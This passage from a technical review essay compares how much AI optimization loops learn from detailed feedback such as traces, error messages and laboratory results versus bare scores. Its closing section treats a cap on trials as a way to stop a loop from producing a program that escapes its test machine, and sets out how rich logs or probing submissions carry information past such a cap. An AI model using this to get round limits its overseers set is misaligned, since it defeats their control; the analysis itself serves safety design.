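The agent that reads traces also does more computation per trial. Equal numbers of trials are still the right comparison if trials are slow and expensive, but some of the gain might come from the extra computation rather than the traces' content. The ablation doesn't include a control in which the agent reads equally long traces from an unrelated task. If the agent still wrote better harnesses after reading those, the reading would have drawn out ability it already had. The row of independent attempts does show that the agent rarely wrote harnesses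 as good as those it wrote after reading the real traces.

Leaked answers could also explain part of the gap. The traces record how the classifier handled particular cases, so an agent could tailor a harness to them, and the accuracies in the table appear to come from those same cases. Much of the improvement did carry over to new cases. The harness that Lee and colleagues selected was right on 48.6% of held-out test examples, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2%. Lee and colleagues don't give held-out results for the searches without traces, so the size of the gap on new cases is unknown.

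### Why the summaries didn't help

In this ablation, summaries written by a language model added almost nothing to the scores, although a summary can be easier to use than the trace it comes from. Lee and colleagues think the summaries left out the details that the agent needed for a diagnosis.

Harnesses are especially vulnerable to this because a decision at one point can cause a failure much later. Suppose a harness stores only the first 50 cases, and none of them involves fraud. When a fraud case arrives later, the classifier labels it theft. A summary might show only that the classifier confuses fraud with theft, which suggests adding a definition of fraud to the instructions. The trace would show that the classifier had no examples of fraud, which suggests changing the rule for storing cases.

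The writer of a summary also has to choose what to include before anyone knows which comparison will matter. Lee and colleagues describe a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Two early harnesses each combined a repair to the program's structure with a rewrite of its prompt (the written instructions to the model), and both scored worse than before. The agent noticed that they shared the prompt rewrite, suspected that this was the cause, and tested the structural repairs separately. It later tried a safer change that only added to the existing harness, which produced the best harness of the run. To spot the shared rewrite, the agent had to compare the two programs and their results. Separate summaries of the two failures might not have mentioned it.

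That search also shows how hard it can be to rule out leaks, because the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the best harness the search found, compared with 74.7% with the stronger of the two hand-built harnesses it started from. Lee and colleagues checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, which can catch a memorized answer but is less likely to catch a general-looking rule that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

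Although summaries failed in this test, they may still help weaker models. An agent that can search a folder has little need for a summary of its contents. Lee and colleagues say their approach became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved a great deal. They also tested only one way of writing summaries, and a better one might have kept the useful details.

### Reflection compared with reinforcement learning

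In Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, the feedback reaches the model in a much shorter form. GEPA improves the prompts in a system that makes one or more calls to a language model. It works as follows:

1. Choose an existing version of the system at random from those that do best on at least one validation task. This keeps a version that is good at unusual tasks even if its average is lower.
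2. Run it on a small batch of training tasks and record the model's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
3. Collect a score and any text that the evaluator produced on the way to the score, such as compiler errors or a list of unmet requirements.
4. Show a language model one of the current prompts together with this record, and ask it to work out what caused the successes and failures and to write a better prompt.
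5. Run the same batch with the new prompt. If the score improves, add the new version to the pool and test it on the validation tasks.

The fourth step is reflection, which is also a step in *optimize_anything*, the software that returns side information with each score. In one of GEPA's tasks, a system had to answer questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first result. After several rounds, the prompt included an explanation that the first search often finds only one of the things the question is about, and an instruction to look for whatever is missing. Its example was a question about the population of a region, where the first search had found only a small parish within that region.

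Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times, then changes the model's weights to make the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Across six tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, GEPA scored 6% higher than GRPO on average. GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, or about 690 at the lowest.

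The comparison between GEPA and GRPO doesn't isolate the value of text feedback, because almost everything else changed too. GRPO adjusts billions of weights in small steps, while GEPA rewrites a few prompts, and a single new sentence can change the model's behaviour on every task. GEPA might therefore need fewer runs than GRPO even if both received only scores. The model's weights stay fixed under GEPA, so any improvement comes from making better use of what the model could already do. GEPA's budget also counts only running and evaluating the system, not the computing used for reflection. Agrawal and colleagues did measure the final scores on held-out questions, so the improvement is unlikely to come from simply copying training answers.

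Like GEPA, MIPROv2 changes only prompts, so comparing the two avoids the difference between changing prompts and changing weights. Over all the tasks and models, GEPA raised scores by 13% and MIPROv2 by 5.6%. The two methods also search differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the text feedback.

GEPA did badly on the harness task. Lee and colleagues gave it the same model and number of tests as their own system, and its harnesses had a median accuracy of 32.6% and a best of 40.2%. Both figures are slightly below those for independent attempts. They estimate that GEPA works with about 8,000 tokens of feedback per step. That may be enough to find a missing instruction in a prompt, but too little to find a mistake in a program that stores and retrieves hundreds of examples.

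### The same optimizer with more feedback

*Control-Data Flow Separation* (Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how automatic edits to a prompt can delete the formatting instructions that the surrounding program depends on. To study which parts of their solution mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the same optimizer. One received only a batch's average loss, a number for how far its results were from the target, and the other also received feedback on each example. Both versions used the same models, formatting safeguards and budget.

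One task was to review scientific papers. A lead agent assigned sections to three others and merged their comments, and a language model rated how well the merged comments overlapped with human reviewers' comments. Feedback on each example raised the overlap from 26.9% to 38.0%. In the other task, three agents read a synthetic medical summary and chose one of ten life-insurance ratings, and accuracy rose from 37.8% to 51.1%.

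The insurance task shows why the extra detail could help. A fixed rule adds or subtracts points for each medical condition according to its severity, and the total determines the rating. If the optimizer sees that an applicant with mild asthma got too high a rating, it can look for a mistake in how the prompt treats asthma. The average loss over a batch doesn't show which condition to check.

These gains are less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues tested the optimizer on 30 insurance cases in three runs, and correct answers rose from 34 to 46 out of 90. A version with no safeguards that used only the average loss got 40, which reduces the advantage of detailed feedback to six answers.

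The review scores vary even more. In one test on 12 papers, the unoptimized prompts scored 24.5%, and in another, with OpenAI models, they scored 43.4%. That difference is larger than the 11-point gain from feedback. In the second test, the optimizer with detailed feedback scored 42.2%, slightly below where it started, although with models from Anthropic and Google it gained 8.4 and 6.6 points. The experiment gives some evidence that detail helps, but it can't show by how much.

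The main experiments ran for only three to eight rounds of edits, and the ablation had a smaller budget. As in the harness ablation, the optimizer with more feedback also had more to read. Zhang and colleagues don't say exactly what the feedback on each example contained. If it included the correct ratings, the optimizer could have copied them into the prompt, but that wouldn't have helped directly with the separate test cases. Working out the scoring rule from the ratings would have helped, and would count as real learning from the trials.

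### How an error message can train every token

Reading a log changes what a language model does next, but the effect ends once the log is no longer in the model's context. Training can make the effect permanent by changing the model's weights. The usual training methods can't use an error message to do this because they require a numerical score.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same signal, which is that attempt's reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the problem. If a model attempts a problem eight times and two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each token in the passing attempts gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each token in the failures gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If a single wrong character makes a program fail, the correct lines therefore get the same negative signal as the error. If all eight attempts fail, every signal is zero.

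Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a way to get a separate signal for each token from the error message. They call it self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In distillation, a model learns to imitate the predictions of a stronger teacher. Here the teacher is the same model after it has read the feedback:

1. The model writes an answer without any feedback. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability.
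2. The test machine runs the answer and returns its output, for example "division by zero", the line where it happened and the input that caused it.
3. The program puts the problem and this output into a new prompt. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the prompt includes that attempt as a correct solution.
4. With this prompt, the model goes through its original answer again. It doesn't write a new one. It only calculates how likely it would now be to choose each token, given the tokens before it.
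5. Training changes the weights so that the model's predictions without the feedback move towards its predictions with the feedback.

The signal for a token *y* at position *t* is

*A_t(y) = log [ P(y | problem, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(y | problem, earlier tokens) ]*

In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes a range that ends at *n* + 1, which in Python includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.8 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after. With base-2 logarithms, the plus sign's signal is log₂(0.1/0.8) = −3. If the probability of closing the bracket there rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the bracket's signal is +3. The function's name is as likely as before, so its signal is zero. The model therefore learns which token was wrong and what should replace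 it, although the feedback mentioned neither.

The teacher has to change more slowly than the model it teaches. When Hübotter and colleagues let both change at the same rate, training became unstable and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. With a slower teacher, accuracy reached about 50%.

### What the error messages added

Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model solved 27.9% before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, averaged over three runs each. SDPO made eight attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or 20,480 attempts over 80 steps. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts GRPO needed.

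In this comparison, SDPO differed from GRPO in two ways. The model received error messages, and it received a signal for each token instead of one for each attempt. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's signals over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt got the same number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but clearly better than GRPO.

They also varied what the teacher could read while keeping the training method the same. After 60 steps, the results were:

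| What the teacher read besides the problem | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| The output of the failed tests | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, and the original attempt | 44.5 |

Pass/fail marks are enough to pick out a successful attempt, so the second row uses no more information from the tests than GRPO does. Adding the test output raised accuracy by 5.7 points with the same method and number of steps. This is probably the closest these experiments come to measuring what a log adds to a score. The standard prompt includes the test output only when the model has no successful attempt at a problem, so the gain probably comes from the problems on which GRPO gets no signal.

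On its own, the output helped less than a successful attempt. Adding the original attempt to the prompt made the result worse. The teacher's new answers then stayed closer to the original attempt and produced the same test output 30% of the time, up from 10%.

SDPO also outperforms GRPO without logs. On science questions and tool-use tasks where the only feedback was a score, SDPO used successful attempts as feedback and averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO with the same training time. Part of its improvement over GRPO on programming problems must therefore come from the method rather than the logs.

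Extra computation is a weak explanation here because each step takes only slightly longer than with GRPO. The teacher only processes existing answers, which is much faster than generating new ones.

Leaked answers are a more serious possibility. When a program gives a wrong result, the feedback shows the test's input and expected output. Training used a random half of the tests that measured final accuracy, apparently on the same problems, so a model could memorize some of the expected outputs. Memorizing alone would rarely solve a problem, because the program must also pass the other half of the tests, but the expected outputs could reveal special cases that a pass/fail mark would not. Testing on new problems would show how much of the 5.7 points comes from general programming skill.

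Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) is a related method that uses written critiques to train a model, which won't have them when people use it. In one version, the model answers, reads a critique and answers again, then is trained to give the second answer on its first attempt. In the other, it also learns to predict the critique. Both versions reportedly beat strong baselines on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. A critic that knows the right answer can give some of it away in its comments, so the gain may come more from the critic's knowledge than from the trial.

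Hübotter and colleagues tried a simpler method, training the model on the successful corrections it wrote after reading the feedback. The model reached 42.7% on the programming problems, only a little better than GRPO, and had to write twice as many answers per step as SDPO.

### When reading the errors saved nothing

When a loop needs only one working design, the number of attempts before the first success matters more than average accuracy. Hübotter and colleagues measured that number on 19 of the hardest programming problems, with up to 2,750 attempts at each. They tested the same 8-billion-parameter model with three procedures: repeated attempts without feedback, repeated attempts with the earlier feedback in the prompt, and SDPO, which updated the weights after every 16 attempts.

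| Procedure | Mean attempts until the first success, all 19 problems | The same, nine hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1,145 | 2,180 |
| Earlier feedback in the prompt | 1,141 | 2,121 |
| SDPO | 894 | 1,739 |

A run with no success counted as 2,750 attempts, so the true averages are higher. Reading the feedback saved almost no attempts when the weights stayed fixed. This is more likely because the model couldn't work out the solution from the errors than because it lost old feedback. When it read the feedback on one attempt and tried again, it succeeded less than 1% of the time on nearly all the problems, which also suggests that the expected outputs in the feedback didn't simply give the solutions away. The program dropped the oldest feedback when the prompt reached its limit of 32,000 tokens, but on average this happened only after more than 800 attempts.

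Hübotter and colleagues say SDPO needs about three times fewer attempts, which is true for reaching a 22% chance of success on the nine hardest problems. The averages in the table correspond to smaller savings, of 1.3 and 1.2 times. On two problems SDPO was about 13 times faster than trying without feedback, and on seven it was slower. It was also the only procedure to solve one of the problems, which it did in one run after 321 attempts. The test included only problems that at least one of the three procedures had solved.

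The benefit of SDPO grew with model size. Within one model family, Hübotter and colleagues found it only slightly better than GRPO for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) but much better for the largest they tried (8 billion). In an older family, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. A small model that misreads an error message trains itself on the misreading, which can't happen with a pass/fail mark. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, they got better results by mixing the two signals, with 90% of the weight on the one from the scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the same mixture did slightly worse than error messages and successful attempts alone.

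## Do models learn from the results of laboratory experiments?

A laboratory result is usually less direct than a stack trace. It may be a list of 100 genes with five marked as hits, and the model has to work out what the five have in common.

It is also harder to tell whether the model has learned anything from the experiments, because a language model picks up a lot of biology in training. If it finds more and more useful genes over ten rounds, it may just be working through a list it could have written before the first round.

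Researchers can separate learning from prior knowledge by running the same loop with true results, with shuffled results and with none. Suppose a laboratory switches off 100 genes and finds five hits, meaning genes that have the effect it is looking for. In the shuffled version, the program randomly reassigns the 100 results among the same genes before the model sees them. The prompt has the same length and number of hits, but it no longer shows which genes had the effect. A model that does equally well with true and shuffled results isn't using them. The run without results measures what the model can do from prior knowledge alone.

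Shuffled results can be worse than none, because a model that believes them may spend its next tests on false leads.

### When shuffling did no harm

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), Gupta, Hartford and Liu applied the shuffling test to the agent from *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024), a language model that chooses which genes to switch off. Each run had five rounds, and in each round the agent chose 128 genes from more than 18,000. In the IL2 dataset, for example, a hit is a gene that affects how much interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, the cells produce.

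On that dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 hits with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones over five runs. It found slightly more hits with shuffled results on three of the other four datasets. Across all five datasets, it averaged 53.1 hits with true results and 54.1 with shuffled ones. Random choice would have found about 23 hits on IL2, so the model's prior knowledge helped it a lot in choosing genes, but it apparently learned nothing from the experimental results.

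Two small open models also did no worse with shuffled results than with true ones, though this is weaker evidence. Qwen 2, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 27.8 hits with true results, fewer than the 31 or so expected from choosing at random. A model that can't use its knowledge of genes to beat chance is unlikely to learn much from a list of hits either.

The results did contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues gave the same feedback to a simple statistical method, which fits a linear model to past results and favours candidates with a high or uncertain prediction. Its only description of each gene was an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the gene's name inside Qwen. The method averaged 54 hits, almost twice as many as Qwen.

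*BioDiscoveryAgent* reported that the agent's choices were more alike from run to run when it could see earlier results. This shows that the results influenced its choices, but they may not have improved them.

### A newer model that used the results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) ran the test on newer models and came to a different conclusion in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* Their data came from Cell Painting, in which biologists stain cells with six fluorescent dyes, photograph them and use software to measure thousands of features, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The dataset covers about 8,000 genes, each knocked out separately. A gene is a hit for a feature if knocking it out changes that feature by a statistically significant amount.

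For each of ten features, they ran ten campaigns per method. A campaign had ten rounds of 100 genes. Only 1–2% of the genes were hits, so by the earlier entropy formula the pass/fail marks for 100 randomly chosen genes carry at most about 14 bits. The averages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were:

| What the model received | Hits among 1,000 genes |
|---|---|
| Random choice of genes, with no model | 11.0 |
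| Shuffled results | 18.4 |
| No results | 20.4 |
| True results (hit or miss, with a p-value) | 29.3 |
| True results, a richer readout and a register of hypotheses | 31.4 |

With true results, the model found 8.9 more hits than it did from prior knowledge alone. With shuffled results, it found 2 fewer on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but it did clearly worse on four of the ten features.

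The model used the results mostly to pick genes related to each hit. If one protein in a complex (a group of proteins that work together) turned out to matter, the model tested the genes for the others. The gain therefore depended on how closely the hits were related. True results raised the number of hits from 17.0 to 43.1 on one feature, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another.

The surrounding program may explain part of the result. After each round, it counted the first few letters of successful genes' names and put the five most common beginnings in the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so this list helps identify other genes worth testing. Shuffling the results also corrupts the list, so the test can't separate what the model inferred from what the list provided. No baseline simply tested every gene whose name began like that of a previous hit.

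The last row of the table is the closest these gene studies come to comparing a score with a detailed outcome. For each tested gene, the model was also given the ten features that had changed most, and it kept a record of its hypotheses and its confidence in each. For one feature, the model inferred that hits from several unrelated pathways all stopped cells from dividing, because they had changed the texture of the nucleus in the same way, which a list of hits and misses would not show.

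Yet the changes together added only 2.1 hits. Without one feature, where the average rose from 37.5 to 48.3, the gain would be about 1.1. The readout and the register were also introduced together, so either could be responsible. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that the simpler version had already found nearly every member of the large complexes, and that the library contained few hits that only the richer readout could reveal. If so, the small gain reflects this task more than the value of rich readouts in general.

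The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from true results, which wasn't statistically significant. Much of its trouble was with following instructions. When it received results, 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the library, though they were real genes and often from the right families. The program replaced them with genes chosen at random. The share of proposals outside the library rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth, when the model had the most results to learn from. For Sonnet 4.6, the overall share was 9%.

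So the older model may have drawn sensible conclusions from the results and then failed to act on them. The upgrade changed other things too, including knowledge and reasoning, and Wainrib and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to any one of them.

### Hiding the results of 20 screens

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark from 1,389 CRISPR screens, which use gene editing to switch many genes off (or on) and record which ones matter. They trained their own system on 1,349 of the screens and kept 20 for testing. As in the Cell Painting study, each run had ten rounds of 100 genes.

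The results were hidden instead of shuffled, so the model saw which genes it had already tested but not which were hits. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, with a penalty for invented genes and unfilled places.

| Model | Results hidden | Results shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.55 | 3.86 | 9% |
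| Kimi K2.6 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.32 | 2.65 | 14% |

All five models tested both with and without the experimental results did worse without them. The loss was small. Gemini found 24.6% of all the hits with the results and 22.9% without them. Edwards and colleagues call the effect modest and conclude that the models' choices still depended mainly on what they knew before the first round. The comparison covers only 20 screens and has no margins of error, so the exact gains are uncertain, but it would be surprising if all five models gained by luck.

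AssayFormer, a much smaller neural network with about 4.4 million parameters, made better use of the later rounds. Edwards and colleagues trained it on the 1,349 older screens. In the last stage of training, they rewarded it only for hits beyond those found by a version that couldn't see the results. On the test screens, it scored 4.83 by itself, slightly more than Gemini. When Gemini chose the first three rounds and AssayFormer the other seven, the score rose to 5.67.

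In one screen, AssayFormer had the results for 300 genes, 24 of them hits. The next 100 genes it chose included 11 hits, compared with 7 when Edwards and colleagues hid those results.

AssayFormer had learned in training which genes tend to be hits together, an advantage the language models lacked. That knowledge makes a new hit more informative, and AssayFormer made better use of the results than Qwen3.6-27B, a network thousands of times larger.

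### Model, task or control?

These studies used different models, different tasks and different controls, and any of the three might explain why they disagree.

| Study and model | Unit | No results | Shuffled | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hits | not tested | 54.1 | 53.1 |
| Wainrib and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits | 20.1 | not tested | 21.8 |
| Wainrib and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hits | 20.4 | 18.4 | 29.3 |
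| Edwards and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple of random choice | 4.38 | not tested | 4.71 |

The choice of control is the least likely explanation for the conflicting findings. In the Cell Painting study, shuffled results did somewhat more harm than missing ones, so shuffling should make a difference easier to detect. Yet the study that used only shuffling found no difference, even though false results should have hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance if it had been using them.

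Model capability is a better-supported explanation, since Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differed so much on the same task with the same prompts. But this compares only two models from one company, and much of the difference may come from how well they follow instructions. Among the five models on the CRISPR benchmark, stronger models didn't gain more from seeing the results. Qwen, the weakest, gained 0.33, the same as Gemini, the strongest. Perhaps a model needs a certain level of ability to use the results at all, and all five were above it.

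The task probably matters at least as much, because results help more when a model has less prior knowledge to draw on. On the CRISPR benchmark, the prompt describes the experiment in plain terms, and the biological literature often covers the subject. One test screen looked for genes that protect cells from the drug RSL3, which blocks the protein GPX4. In the example Edwards and colleagues print, the first batch of 99 contained 12 hits, including GPX4. In Cell Painting, the target is a measurement such as the average brightness of one dye in the nucleus, and few papers discuss which genes affect that. Without any results, Gemini found 4.4 times as many hits as random choice on the CRISPR screens, while Sonnet 4.6 found 1.9 times as many on Cell Painting.

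The number of rounds also differed. With five rounds, only four choices can draw on earlier results, compared with nine in ten rounds. In the Cell Painting study, the advantage of true results grew as they accumulated. In half as many rounds, a gain like those on the CRISPR benchmark might account for two or three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53 hits. On single datasets, true results led to anywhere from 2 more hits than shuffled ones to 6 fewer, so an effect that small could have gone unnoticed.

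The original finding therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned little or nothing in that setting, but it no longer holds for language models in general. Measuring how much of the change is due to the models would require running an older and a newer model on both kinds of task, which none of the three studies did.

### Repeated advice or a single recommendation

In some loops, the language model improves a statistical predictor instead of choosing candidates directly. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, studied such a loop on 36 protein assays. Each assay had measured the effects of thousands of single amino acid changes. The predictor started with 96 measurements, about one laboratory plate, and received 96 more in each of six rounds.

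Before each new plate, Claude Opus 5 read a diagnostic report on the predictor. It showed how well the predictor ranked variants it hadn't been fitted to, where in the protein its errors were largest, and whether its uncertainty estimates were reliable. Claude could then change 15 settings, including the rule for choosing the next 96 variants. The program kept a change to the predictor only if it improved the ranking in a cross-validation test, which repeatedly hides part of the acquired data and predicts it from the rest.

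The main outcome was how well the predictor ranked variants in a sealed test set, on a transformed correlation scale where typical scores were about 0.6. With the language model in full control, the score was 0.008 lower than with random changes to the settings (95% confidence interval −0.034 to +0.018). The model did better on a second measure, the share of the best variants that the predictor placed in its top 96, raising it from 35.9% to 39.1%.

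Two further comparisons tested the value of feedback:

- The model made one recommendation in the first round, and the program then kept those settings while it retrained the predictor on each new plate. Compared with this, advice in every round changed the ranking score by −0.011, with an interval from −0.028 to +0.007. The share of top variants was almost the same.
- The model received one number, the predictor's cross-validation score, in place of the diagnostic report. The mean ranking score changed by only 0.0006. The share of top variants was slightly higher with the single number, at 40.3% compared with 39.1%.

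Zeng and Luo caution that they haven't shown the alternatives to be equivalent. They decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.02 as negligible in their main comparison, but that comparison couldn't rule out a larger one. The two feedback results don't establish equivalence either. The interval for repeated advice includes at most a small benefit to the ranking, but it also includes a loss of more than 0.02.

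One recommendation may have been enough because the model's advice hardly depends on the protein, so it doesn't need to be repeated after every plate. In six of the explanations printed in the paper, all from the first round and covering three different proteins, the model gives nearly the same advice, which is to fit the data less closely and choose the next variants for diversity.

The "diagnostic report" described the predictor's errors, and the model saw nothing else from the assays, so the experiment has less bearing on rich laboratory readouts than the report's name might suggest. In every version of the loop, the predictor learned from all 672 measurements, so even a version without repeated advice had plenty of laboratory feedback.

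The language model clearly helped in one arrangement, where the program chose variants at random and the model changed only the predictor. The ranking score rose from 0.603 to 0.647. Zeng and Luo didn't compare repeated advice with a single recommendation in that arrangement, so repetition may have helped.

### A computational test with the labels removed

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, limited the role of prior knowledge in another way. Their work is computational, and the loop searches for the equation behind a simulated system, such as an enzyme reaction or a law of motion. In three of their four benchmarks, they replaced the variable names with neutral ones and left out the task description, so the model couldn't recognize a textbook problem from its wording.

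The loop divides the work between a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a numerical program:

1. The language model proposes several forms of equation, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off.
2. The program fits each one to the data and calculates how strongly the data support it.
3. It chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain. This is the mutual information between the experiment's result and the unknown equation, including the values of its constants.
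4. After the experiment, the language model sees all the data, how well supported each equation is, and the residuals, which are the gaps between an equation's predictions and the measurements. It then proposes new equations.

A drug may slow an enzyme by competing with the molecule the enzyme normally acts on, or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. The equations for both mechanisms might fit the first measurements. Adding a large amount of the normal molecule distinguishes the two mechanisms, because it crowds out a competing drug but not one that attaches elsewhere.

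Yuh and colleagues report that giving the language model this numerical feedback improved the loop's predictions. In the protein study, a report on a predictor's errors made no visible difference, perhaps because the model had less freedom to act on it. If the residuals of a straight line curve upwards, Yuh and colleagues' model can propose a curved equation, while a model restricted to 15 settings has fewer ways to use what it reads. This is only a guess, because a simulation also produces cleaner data than a laboratory and the two studies differ in many other respects.

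### Stored results and live experiments

None of these studies ran a new laboratory experiment. In the gene and protein studies, when the model chose a gene or a variant, a program looked up the result in a table of measurements that a laboratory had made years earlier. These are real biological data, unlike the output of a simulator, but looking up old results differs from running each experiment as the model chooses it, in ways that could make feedback look either more or less valuable.

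Results read from a stored table are cleaner than those from a live campaign, where a plate may fail, two plates may give different readings for the same gene, and the hit rate may drift from week to week. Wainrib and colleagues used p-values calculated in advance, and they warn that such clean feedback may have been unusually easy to learn from. The simulators in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), another system that chooses its own experiments, also leave out much of the noise, failure and cost of a physical laboratory.

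The answers may also be in the model's training data. Papers about a public dataset often name its strongest hits, which would raise the model's score without feedback and leave less room for the experimental results to improve it. Edwards and colleagues trained AssayFormer on screens from 2021 or earlier and tested on later ones. That keeps the test fair for AssayFormer, but the language models were trained much later, and their training data could have included papers about any of the screens.

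A replay also limits which experiments a model can choose. Nearly half of Sonnet 4.5's choices were unusable because the genes weren't in the stored library, though a live laboratory could have obtained many of them. Even a detailed outcome in a replay contains only what somebody chose to record at the time, whereas a live loop can repeat a doubtful measurement, photograph the cells again or run a new kind of test.

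*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Robin that uses laboratory results to change the hypotheses it considers next. Some of its agents search the literature and others analyse data. This process is slow. *auto-psych* (2026), which automates a cycle of theories and experiments in cognitive science, points out that each round of laboratory work has to wait for scientists to carry out the experiments.

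Laboratory experiments are slow, which makes it hard to include controls. The Cell Painting study ran 800 campaigns of 1,000 genes each, which would have required 800,000 gene tests in a real laboratory. A live test with shuffled results would require a second campaign in which the laboratory knowingly misleads the model. Without a control, researchers can't tell whether a loop that improved over six live rounds would have improved just as much if the model had ignored every result.

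A cheaper control would split each plate between two copies of the model. One copy would see the results before choosing its half, and the other would be told only what it had already tested. Both halves would be run with the same reagents and machines on the same day, so the difference in hits would measure how much the first copy had learned from the results.

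## When does a limit on trials still limit optimization?

A company may want a loop to be good at ordinary design work but too weak to produce one particular result, such as a program that can break out of its test machine. A limit of 20 trials is an attractive way to do this because anyone can check it.

Bank cards rely on a limit on trials. A thief who gets three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. The limit works because the cash machine shows only whether the whole PIN is right, and the thief starts with no information about it. The limit would be much weaker if the machine showed which digits were right, or if the owner had used her year of birth.

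For a loop, a limit on trials works if three conditions hold:

1. Only a coarse score reaches anything that chooses candidates. The generator chooses candidates, but so do a person who rewrites its instructions, a program that picks the final design, and a later run that starts from this one's results.
2. Whoever sets the limit knows how many values the score can take. Anything else the loop can observe, such as a crash or the time a test took, counts as part of the score.
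3. The blind success probability is low enough to stay small after feedback has multiplied it.

With a *k*-level score and a blind success probability of *b*, the chance of success after *T* trials is then at most *k*^*T* × *b*. Someone who wants to keep that chance at or below *r* can turn the formula around:

*T ≤ log₂(r / b) / log₂ k*

The table gives the largest number of trials that keeps the ceiling at or below 1 in 1,024.

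| What each trial returns | *b* = 2^-40 | *b* = 2^-20 | *b* = 2^-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| A score with 8 levels | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A one-kilobyte log | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mistake about *b* can do as much harm as a mistake about the score. If the company assumes *b* is 2^-40 but it is actually 2^-20, the company will allow 30 pass/fail trials when only ten are safe. If *b* is actually 2^-10, the generator is already at the permitted level before its first trial.

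### Twenty trials with richer results

For the earlier target, which has a blind success probability of 2^-40, the chance of success after 20 pass/fail trials is at most about one in a million. If each trial instead returns a grade from 0 to 7, it can provide 3 bits, so 20 trials can provide up to 60 bits, more than the 40 the target needs. With these grades, the chance of success is at most 50% after 13 trials, and after 14 the number of trials no longer limits it.

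A single trial that returns a one-kilobyte log is enough to remove this limit. A kilobyte is about a dozen lines of text and can hold about 8,000 bits, 200 times as many as the target needs.

In both cases the counting argument no longer rules out success, but success may still be unlikely. Consider two scores for the lock with 40 on/off switches, each with eight possible values. The first shows which of three chosen switches are in the right position, so 14 trials are enough to find the whole setting. The second stays at 0 until at least 34 switches are right, then rises by one point for each further switch. Only about four settings in a million score above 0, so a loop that starts with no information gets a nonzero score in at most about one run in 12,000 and almost always ends with a blind guess.

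Both scores allow 60 bits in 20 trials. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the task, which people who count trials hope not to need.

### How information gets around the count

A single trial can contain thousands of measurements. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. The project ran for six months in six rounds, which could be counted as six trials. The laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. Even if each mixture had returned only a pass or a fail, the six trials could have provided up to 29,527 bits. OpenAI's announcement of the project puts the count at more than 36,000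 mixtures.

A loop can also submit a candidate that has no chance of success, just to learn from its score. Suppose a competition has five items with hidden labels, each 0 or 1. Entrants submit a probability that each label is 1 and get back one number, the log-loss. This is the average of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the entry gave to the true label.

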